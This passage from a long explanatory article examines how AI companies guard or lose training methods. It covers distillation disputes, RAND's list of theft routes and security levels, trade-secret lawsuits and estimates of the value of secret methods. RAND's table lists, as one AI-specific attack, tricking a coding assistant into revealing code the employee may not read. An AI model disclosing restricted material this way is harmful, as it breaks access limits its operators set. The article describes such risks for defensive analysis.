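Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the reasoning can also keep harmful information from users. A model may go through such information in its reasoning and then give a safe answer that leaves it out, so showing the reasoning would reveal it. Training the model to keep harmful information out of its reasoning instead would bring back the monitoring problem that OpenAI raised with o1.

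But they think that from a safety perspective alone, it would be better to let users see the full reasoning. Only a small number of safety researchers can now check how these models think, and millions of users might notice problems they miss. They suggest that companies consider disclosing the reasoning of older models, which seems a sensible compromise. Once open-weight models have caught up with an old closed model, its traces are no longer worth much to rivals, but researchers could still learn from them how a widely used system behaved. The safety argument for secrecy is much stronger for a company's newest model. Even then, it is a reason to stop people from collecting traces in bulk, not to refuse a few hundred to an outside researcher the company has vetted.

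### Whether companies should be able to forbid distillation

The dispute extends to learning from visible answers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defended distillation in a blog post in summer 2026, calling it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works". He warned that restricting it would disadvantage the United States. This could happen, for example, if American developers obeyed a ban while foreign ones ignored it.

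Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines did not need fake accounts to use it. A broad ban on distillation could make this kind of work illegal too.

The case against permitting such copying is partly financial. A company that spends billions on a model earns less from it if a competitor can cheaply copy much of its ability and give the result away. If copying were easy enough, fewer companies might pay for the original research. Critics usually reply that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and articles scraped from the web. That makes the companies' complaint look hypocritical, but it doesn't address the concern that dangerous skills could be copied without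 safeguards.

Both sides also have business interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models that others want to copy. Meta has released open-weight models and would benefit from being free to learn from its competitors.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because few people want to ban distillation altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Kratsios condemned covert copying on an industrial scale but praised legitimate distillation as important to open innovation. The hard case is a developer who pays for an account in its own name, asks ordinary questions and trains a competing model on the answers. The terms of service forbid this, but Zuckerberg's principle would seem to allow it. Much of what Anthropic alleges is easier to judge, because a government could punish companies for using stolen credit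 cards, or for secretly passing their customers' data to a competitor, without deciding whether distillation itself is wrong.

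## How staff, gossip and theft carry training methods out of companies

Even a very successful distillation campaign does not reveal the training recipe. A rival that wants the recipe has to rediscover it, as DeepSeek appears to have done, or get it from inside the company. Employees can take it to a new job, let parts of it slip in conversation or steal the files, and outsiders can spy or break in.

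### Why a recipe is harder to guard than weights

The valuable parts of a training recipe can be tiny. An engineer could explain some of ByteDance's improvements to GRPO to a rival in a minute.

A company can forbid copies of its weights on laptops, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate a training method that completely. Encrypting the code, for instance, doesn't stop an engineer from talking about the method.

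Spies can also steal a training method in ways that wouldn't work for a terabyte of weights, and a photograph of a whiteboard may be enough. The RAND study cites experiments from 2016 in which friendly hackers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. A company's own AI tools are a newer risk, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest part of a secret training method to an employee who doesn't have permission to read it.

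### The 44 routes in RAND's study

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and collected judgments from 20 experts, ten of them in person. It also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts said which attacks were feasible for attackers of five strengths, and RAND converted their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. It then compared those scores with scores for the defences to find where protection was too weak.

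The result is a list of 44 routes, or "attack vectors", in nine classes. The examples here apply them to a training recipe.

| Class | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting out-of-date software on a researcher's laptop |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials | 3 | Tricking an engineer into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Finding a flaw in the login system |
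| Going around the access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy in a chat log |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an engineer |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Listening to a meeting through the conference equipment |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Setting up a fake research partnership |

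RAND took 38 of the routes from its earlier report on protecting weights. Most of the six new ones exist because people can see a method or talk about it. They include former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone without their realising it. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might ask a few friendly technical questions, and a researcher used to open discussion might answer them.

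The weakest attacker in the study is one person with some knowledge of security, several days and $1,000. The experts thought even this person could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered software packages, former employees and staff who can be tricked. These attacks take little skill because they rely mainly on failures by the company's people or in its procedures. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker and considered them the most important threat.

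These ratings describe what attackers could do, not how often they do it. Three of the participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, which may have affected what they emphasised. The history of o1 gives a rough check, since gossip about the project reached the press before the release but the training method did not. A private leak to a rival would be harder to detect than a leak to the press.

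### One recipe at five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The main tool is compartmentalisation, which limits each employee to the projects and facts their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it by following one training recipe through all five levels. Suppose the recipe is for training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, and a researcher who prepares practice problems needs to know how hard they should be.

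| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | She logs in and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Her manager asks the training team, whose leader sends a summary |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | An authorised colleague writes a summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer |
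| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state behind them | She does not know who works on the recipe, and two people bring the summary on a portable drive |

At level 2 and above, a hacker who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe. For reinforcement learning, the summary may be one of the most valuable parts. "Use problems that the model solves sometimes but not always" answers her question and is close to one of ByteDance's improvements. Compartments protect code, exact settings and records of failed experiments much better than they protect an idea short enough to state in a sentence.

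Level 3 would be noticeable but tolerable, since defence contractors already work similarly. At Level 4, researchers would have to leave their phones and watches outside the secure rooms, work without Wi-Fi and be searched on the way out. They could work remotely only from approved locations. The company would restrict foreign travel, review publications and social media posts, and search building-entry records and staff communications for unusual patterns. People with the most sensitive access would have to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure.

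The company might also circulate slightly different versions of a recipe so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. It would have to choose the differences carefully, because a small change to a setting can spoil a training run.

At level 5, nobody could work on the most secret methods from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Only people with security clearance from one country would have access, which would be a serious problem for companies that recruit researchers worldwide. These rules would apply even when they delayed an urgent repair.

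Nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at the same time. RAND considers this particularly difficult for AI research, which often requires people to combine ideas from several areas. For example, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on small models because the models were too weak, not because the method was flawed. If the base models and the training had been handled by separate teams that could not share information, finding this out might have taken much longer.

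Most of the experts accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets are valuable enough to justify such measures. RAND deliberately leaves that decision to the companies. But a company can't wait until it is certain, because the buildings, staff vetting and supply chains for level 5 can take years to prepare, probably with government help.

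### Researchers who change employers

A researcher can also resign and join a competitor. Many employers outside California try to delay this with non-compete clauses, which bar employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce these clauses. Its courts have also refused to block a move just because the person would find it hard not to use what they learned in the old job.

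Google DeepMind is based in London, and British law allows noncompete clauses if they are a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate interests, according to TechSpot. Former employees said that DeepMind often imposed six-month noncompetes on people working on its Gemini models and year-long ones on senior researchers. Some receive full pay during this "garden leave". In TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, one former employee calls a year "forever in AI" and asks who would want to hire somebody who can't start for that long.

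That is also why the clauses protect secrets well. A one-year clause lasts longer than OpenAI's ten months of secrecy before o1, and a six-month clause lasts longer than DeepSeek then took to match o1. By the time a researcher starts the new job, much of what they know may be public or out of date. The employer also doesn't have to prove that any particular fact is secret. However, it may be paying people to do nothing, and the clause also applies to researchers who know nothing worth protecting.

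Researchers who change companies do not always bring useful knowledge of training methods with them. One researcher who left OpenAI for a competitor before o1's release had underrated the Strawberry models, so the new employer seems to have benefited little.

### What the law lets them take

Without non-compete clauses, a Californian company has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. American law protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law still allows rivals to discover the same information independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Moonshot and DeepSeek would therefore have been free to rebuild o1's method from public hints and their own experiments.

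Departing researchers may use their general skill and experience, such as diagnosing an unstable training run or recognising when a model is exploiting its reward. They may also use anything already published, including GRPO. They may not take or share confidential code, unpublished settings or a private set of practice tasks, even from memory.

Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. People often treat it as part of a researcher's experience, but under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's law, it can qualify for protection if long and expensive research showed that a process does not work. In autumn 2024, a researcher who knew that neither tree search nor process rewards were necessary could have saved a competitor months. But the former employer would struggle to enforce that protection, because the researcher could help the competitor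 by not suggesting those ideas, and nobody could tell why.

A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI tested how far an employer is responsible for the secrets its recruits bring. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired its staff to obtain secrets about its Grok chatbot. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, the complaint described misconduct by eight former employees. It accused two of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not allege that the recruiter had told them to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) quotes her as saying that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were missing.

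xAI tried again with a complaint centred on one former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, and lost again on 15 June. Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI cannot refile the case. The ruling concerned OpenAI's responsibility and did not decide whether the engineers had broken the law. It does suggest that a company can question its recruits quite freely as long as it neither encourages them to hand over secrets nor knowingly accepts any.

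The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, had much stronger evidence because he had copied files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began uploading them to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The more than 1,000 files cited in the later indictment described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would have helped a rival build the computing systems for training models, but would not have explained how to train a model to reason.

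While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's system: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months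 in prison for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months.

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

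Trade-secret law probably deters people from copying code and data much better than it deters them from using what they remember. Uploads leave records that investigators can find years later, but a researcher can remember how a company rewards its model without leaving any record.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited Ding's arrest among other examples in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American AI companies were practically giving their most important secrets to the Chinese government, and that Ding was probably "just the tip of the iceberg".

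He estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a company using the latest methods would need about a hundredth as much compute as one whose methods were four years old. American export controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies. He also thought that the companies were then inventing the methods that would matter most, including reinforcement learning. He concluded that they had to protect their methods immediately, years before protecting the weights became essential.

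Aschenbrenner described the existing protection as dismal. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Staff gossiped at parties in San Francisco, and anybody could look through the office windows. But he believed companies could protect the secrets, because probably only dozens of people at each company needed the details of a given breakthrough. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He wanted companies to copy these firms' security at once and then, with government help, move to security clearances, constant monitoring and sealed workplaces, much like RAND's top two security levels.

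Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In one sense this happened faster, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reasoning methods about seven months later. But there is no public evidence that either company stole its method from an American one. Sealed offices might have prevented some of the earlier rumours, but they would not have stopped rivals from learning from the product. His measures make most sense for methods that a company uses internally for a long time before releasing anything.

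Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would gain if all its AI companies adopted strict security, despite the usual objection that it slows research. He accepts that a company which slows down by 10% on its own may lose to its American competitors, but the calculation is different if they all slow down together. For example, American companies might make one year's progress per year, and Chinese companies half a year's without leaks. If security stopped all leaks but slowed American research by 10%, the American lead would grow by 0.4 years every year, whereas there would be no lead if everything leaked immediately.

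The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that security slows research by 10%. In this example, the advantage disappears if security halves the speed of American research. Basic precautions probably slow it by much less than 10%, but RAND does not expect them to stop a determined state. The measures that might stop one would reshape the whole organisation, and nobody has measured how much they would slow AI research. Aschenbrenner argues that the government will eventually demand these measures anyway, and that companies will suffer less if they introduce them gradually.

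Secrecy can also hide safety problems. OpenAI says it avoids training o1's chain of thought to be polite, but outsiders can't verify this without seeing the training recipe, and in a strictly compartmentalised company most employees couldn't either. RAND recommends protection for whistleblowers from level 2, but employees can only report problems they can see. A company could let a small safety team look into every compartment, although level 5 would forbid this for the most sensitive ones. Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy helps safety overall, because a lead of one or two years would leave time for caution that a lead of one or two months would not. That may be right, but the extra time helps little if the people who would notice a problem can't see how the company trained the model.

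Companies have since moved some way in his direction. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun keeping some of its technology on offline computers, checking fingerprints at the doors of certain rooms, and blocking internet connections without specific approval. The project clearances it had introduced during o1's development resemble RAND's level 3, while fingerprint checks and offline computers belong to level 4. OpenAI reportedly sped up the changes after DeepSeek released R1, although its public complaint about DeepSeek concerned distillation, which none of these measures would prevent.

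## How much of a lead an unpublished method gives

Strict secrecy slows a company's research, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of an advantage the secrets give. Researchers usually express the value of a method in compute. A method that lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute gives it a twofold advantage. Most secret methods seem to give much less than a tenfold advantage, but the one behind o1 may have given about that much.

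### What the MIT study measured

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate companies' private methods from the compute they spend. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for lucky guesses, and fitted one equation to all of them:

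$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score and $c$ is its training compute. The term $\delta$ is the advantage shared by all models from the same period, which reflects methods that have spread through the field. The term $\nu$ is the advantage shared by one company's models, which the researchers call its "secret sauce". The term $\varepsilon$ covers whatever is specific to a single model.

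They estimated $\beta$ at 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. $\beta$ also converts any other advantage into an equivalent multiple of compute. DeepSeek's company effect was 0.28, and $10^{0.28/0.79}$ is about 2.3, so DeepSeek did as well as a typical small developer would have with 2.3 times the compute. Microsoft's factor was about 60. However, the researchers count training on another model's outputs as part of the secret sauce, so a high factor does not necessarily come from a secret algorithm.

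They then split two kinds of progress into their sources: the rise in the best score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fall in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The table gives each source's contribution in the same units as the left-hand side of the equation.

| Source | Best model (30.2% → 84.6%) | Smallest model above 15% (16.6% → 18.0%) |
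|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire improvement at the frontier. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and was rather inefficient even by OpenAI's standards. Compute explained 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which the researchers round to 80 to 90%. The compute needed for the small models fell about fiftyfold, and private methods contributed about as much as shared ones. A secret method therefore seems to help a company more in making a cheap model than the best one.

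### Why the study may understate secrets

The frontier figure explains why a 2025 model beats a 2023 model, but not why one leading company beats another in the same month. Even if compute drives nearly all progress over the years, methods could still decide which of two companies with similar amounts of compute is ahead.

The study also leaves out the method behind o1, the best-known secret of the period. Mertens and colleagues excluded o1 and nine other reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models used while answering. When they put the ten back in, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. OpenAI had released o1 before GPT-4.5 and had probably trained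 it with less compute.

Even if the study had included o1 throughout, the company term would have captured little of its advantage. That term averages over all of a company's models, so a method that appears late and in only a few of them barely changes it. Most of the gain would be counted in $\varepsilon$, the leftover part, along with differences in fine-tuning and luck. $\varepsilon$ accounts for 32% to 47% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the researchers include. The company averages are also very uncertain for the companies that keep the most secrets. OpenAI's corresponds to about ten times a small developer's efficiency, but the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero.

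Some of the advantage that seems to come from a company's scale can also come from its methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer needed about one-sixth of the LSTM's compute in small training runs, and about one twenty-sixth in runs thirty times larger. A method like this is worth more to a company that can afford bigger runs, but an equation with one fixed advantage per company counts much of the extra gain as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more productive over time, and their estimates rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

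Some secrets are about how to allocate compute. In 2022, Google DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more data. OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, according to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the people who reported OpenAI's mistaken belief about its rivals. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute, at 2023 levels. That number is rough because they extrapolated a long way from small experiments. Still, an advantage of that size would have been easy to mistake for the effect of a larger compute budget.

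The study makes it hard to believe that a company could stay at the frontier for years on clever methods alone, but it is much weaker evidence that secret methods don't matter among companies that can all afford enormous training runs.

### How many months a factor of ten is worth

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a lead of $L$ months in methods is worth a factor of

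$$2^{L/8}$$

in compute. OpenAI's ten months with o1's method before release would be worth $2^{10/8}$, or about 2.4. A three-month lead would be worth about 1.3. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute would need methods about 27 months ahead to make up the difference, since $8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 26.6$.

The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The paper covers only the first stage of training, in 231 models from 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models existed. Newer estimates mostly show faster progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute falls about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year once later training is included.

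| Estimate | Halving time | Value of a ten-month lead | Value of a three-month lead | Lead worth tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.4× | 1.3× | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 6× a year | 4.6 months | 4.5× | 1.6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's 2026 guess, 10× a year | 3.6 months | 6.8× | 1.8× | 12 months |

The newer rates make secrets more valuable, because a company that is a month behind misses more progress. But Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the lead needed to offset a tenfold compute gap could be anywhere from 40 months to 7 months. He also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, or from old methods that give larger gains at larger scales, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms.

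MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates still faster rates, with a median of sixteenfold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter objected that the result depended mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so later developers could easily match them with far less. The rate may describe how fast followers can catch up with an inefficient leader, but it probably overstates how fast the best methods improve.

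All these conversions also assume that methods improve smoothly, but o1's method brought a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much initial training to match o1 on graduate-level science questions. At the eight-month rate, that is about 25 months of ordinary progress, although OpenAI had kept the method secret for only ten months before releasing o1.

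The factor of nine is uncertain, and part of it comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Epoch AI compared two Claude models and attributed roughly equal parts of the gain to the training and to the longer thinking. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Still, the size of a lead seems to depend at least as much on which method a company has as on how many months it has had the method. A few months with a method like o1's could help a company more than any budget increase it could arrange in that time, although a lead of the same length with an ordinary improvement hardly matters.

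### What the gap to open-weight models shows

Another way to estimate the value of secrets is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

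The gap varies with the date and the test. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and the gap will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind by Raschka's method. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six, partly because he thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

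Closed companies' unpublished methods probably give them a lead of more than three months. Shlegeris argues that these companies probably gain little from secret methods, since open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. But he adds in a footnote that the developers of open-weight models probably relied on substantial distillation, so the gap in ability understates how far behind their algorithms are.

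Training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If methods also double the productivity of compute every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a fourteenfold annual increase in compute. By this rough calculation, a model three months behind is equivalent to one trained with about 1.9 times less compute.

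If the leader used twice as much compute as the follower, that would explain the whole gap, and their methods would be about equally efficient. But if the follower also got a threefold gain from distilling the leader's model, the leader's methods would have to be about 2.9 times as efficient to keep it three months ahead. At the eight-month rate, that is a lead of about a year in methods. The compute ratio and the distillation gain are hypothetical, though a threefold gain is in line with Epoch AI's estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold.

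The distinction matters when the follower loses access to the leader's outputs. A company that had relied on distillation would start to fall behind, while one that had independently found equally good methods could carry on as before, even if both had looked equally close to the leader on a benchmark.

The gap between the leading closed companies is also small. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably a few months apart.

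### What an insider knows

Shlegeris has also tried to estimate how much an employee of a leading AI company knows that outsiders do not. He guessed that taking a job at such a company would be about as useful for learning more as a crystal ball that showed him what he would know 2.5 months in the future. The company employees he asked gave similar answers.

Shlegeris was asking what inside knowledge would help him reduce the risks from AI, not estimating how long a training method stays secret. He considered algorithms the least important kind for that purpose, below details of safety training and of how people inside the companies behave. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he often talks to company researchers and sometimes hears what sound like real leaks. A rival in another country might therefore learn much more from an insider than he would.

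His figure is more useful as evidence that secrets don't last as long as they used to. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Shlegeris thinks companies now usually release a model soon after they finish training and testing it, because of competition. He also suspects that fewer secrets are now as important as early reasoning training was.

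### Whether copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap

Many companies have far less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether such companies could close the gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Each approach would have to help the company with less compute much more than the one with more, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

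A poorer company probably has no advantage in inventing better methods. Scarcity may push it to take risks on efficient ideas, but a richer company can run more experiments and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying can be very fast. Ho, who wrote the analysis, had heard that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this hearsay is true, the five months before Anthropic released its own reasoning model are a poor measure of how long it took to work out the method. In biology, a small academic team had only a general outline of how Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, but built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2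 scored 90%.

Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a new model, while the rival moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out what works, even if they copy. Richer companies also copy, especially from competitors that publish their methods.

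DeepSeek's R1 does not fit this argument well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a speculative guess. R1 roughly matched o1 four months after o1-preview came out. If the compute needed halves every eight months, four months of general progress would reduce it by a factor of only 1.4, so most of the difference must have come from other sources, such as DeepSeek's own efficiency, distillation or an error in the estimate. But Epoch AI's conclusion is about staying level with the frontier, and R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already improved on. Epoch AI also allows that a breakthrough as large as reasoning could be an exception.

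### Could AI research assistants widen the lead?

A secret method could become more valuable if it produces a model that speeds up the company's own research. The company could use the model to find further improvements, train a better model with them and repeat this before rivals had the first version. If this made its research 50% faster than theirs, its lead would grow by six months every year. Shlegeris expects a company confident of its lead to feel less pressure to release its models. Outsiders would then hear less at a time when insiders' two months of extra knowledge covered much more progress.

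AI already does much of the programming at these companies. *RSI for AI*, by billshope1, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller sign of the same change at OpenAI. On about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool added code that would have taken very high effort.

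AI can write much of a company's code without clearly speeding up its research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, even though AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. People still had to correct or guide about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. If this 30% increase were real and rivals did not share it, it would add three or four months to Google's lead each year, but the data are too noisy to show whether it is real.

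A shortage of compute could also limit the effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which a model's ability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the available algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If $A$ is 100 and $T$ is 10, ability is 100. An army of AI researchers could raise $A$ to 1,000 without changing that at all, whereas doubling the compute would raise ability to 400. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that reality has some of this character, since the largest past improvements needed large training runs to pay off. Ho agrees that compute will probably be a strong constraint, but thinks improvements in data might depend on it less.

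Rivals could also benefit from the AI models that a leading company uses to do research. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to develop GPT-7, and GPT-7 to develop GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a competitor could use it to develop GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. OpenAI could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

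## Why companies publish: prestige, hiring and market position

A company that publishes a training method gives its competitors something it could have kept secret for months. In return, it may earn credit among researchers, hire them more easily and win more users. The benefits and drawbacks depend on what it publishes.

| What the company publishes | What outsiders can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
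| Results | Judge or check what the model achieved | o1's exam scores |
| Weights | Run, adapt and study the model | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Training recipe | Train their own models the same way | ByteDance's DAPO |

DeepSeek published all three for R1, except for most of its practice tasks. OpenAI published only results and a few sample traces for o1.

### Credit for whoever publishes first

In academic science, a researcher gets no credit for a discovery that nobody else knows about. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture slides from MIT, outlines how economists describe a system in which researchers have a lot of freedom to choose their projects and the rewards go to whoever establishes priority, usually by publishing in a journal. Coming second earns very little, so a scientist who withholds a result risks losing the credit to someone who publishes first.

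A company that keeps its methods secret also risks losing credit for them. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, but DeepSeek's training recipe is the one that went through peer review at Nature. Apart from Mark Chen's post on X, outsiders have little evidence of which ideas OpenAI had first.

Companies care about scientific credit largely because the researchers they want to hire care about it. Researchers who may change jobs want work that a future employer can read, and many also want their peers to know what they have done. A company can offer the chance to publish on top of a salary, or instead of part of one.

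### What biologists gave up for scientific freedom

Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether researchers accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Ordinary salary data can't settle the question, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Suppose a strong candidate gets two offers of $110,000 that allow publishing and one of $120,000 that doesn't. A weaker candidate gets one offer of $60,000 that allows publishing and two of $70,000 that don't. Each would have to give up $10,000 to publish. But across all six offers, the jobs that allow publishing pay about $93,000 on average and the others about $87,000, so allowing publication seems to go with higher pay.

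Stern got around this by comparing offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and found 66 with more than one job offer, 164 offers in all. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer let scientists publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research there.

When he pooled everyone's offers, jobs with more scientific freedom paid more, as in the invented example. But when he compared the offers each person had received, the freer jobs paid less, even with university jobs left out.

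Williams sets out the model behind the study. In slightly simplified notation, the wage is

$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\phi\beta_s - \alpha_s)S$$

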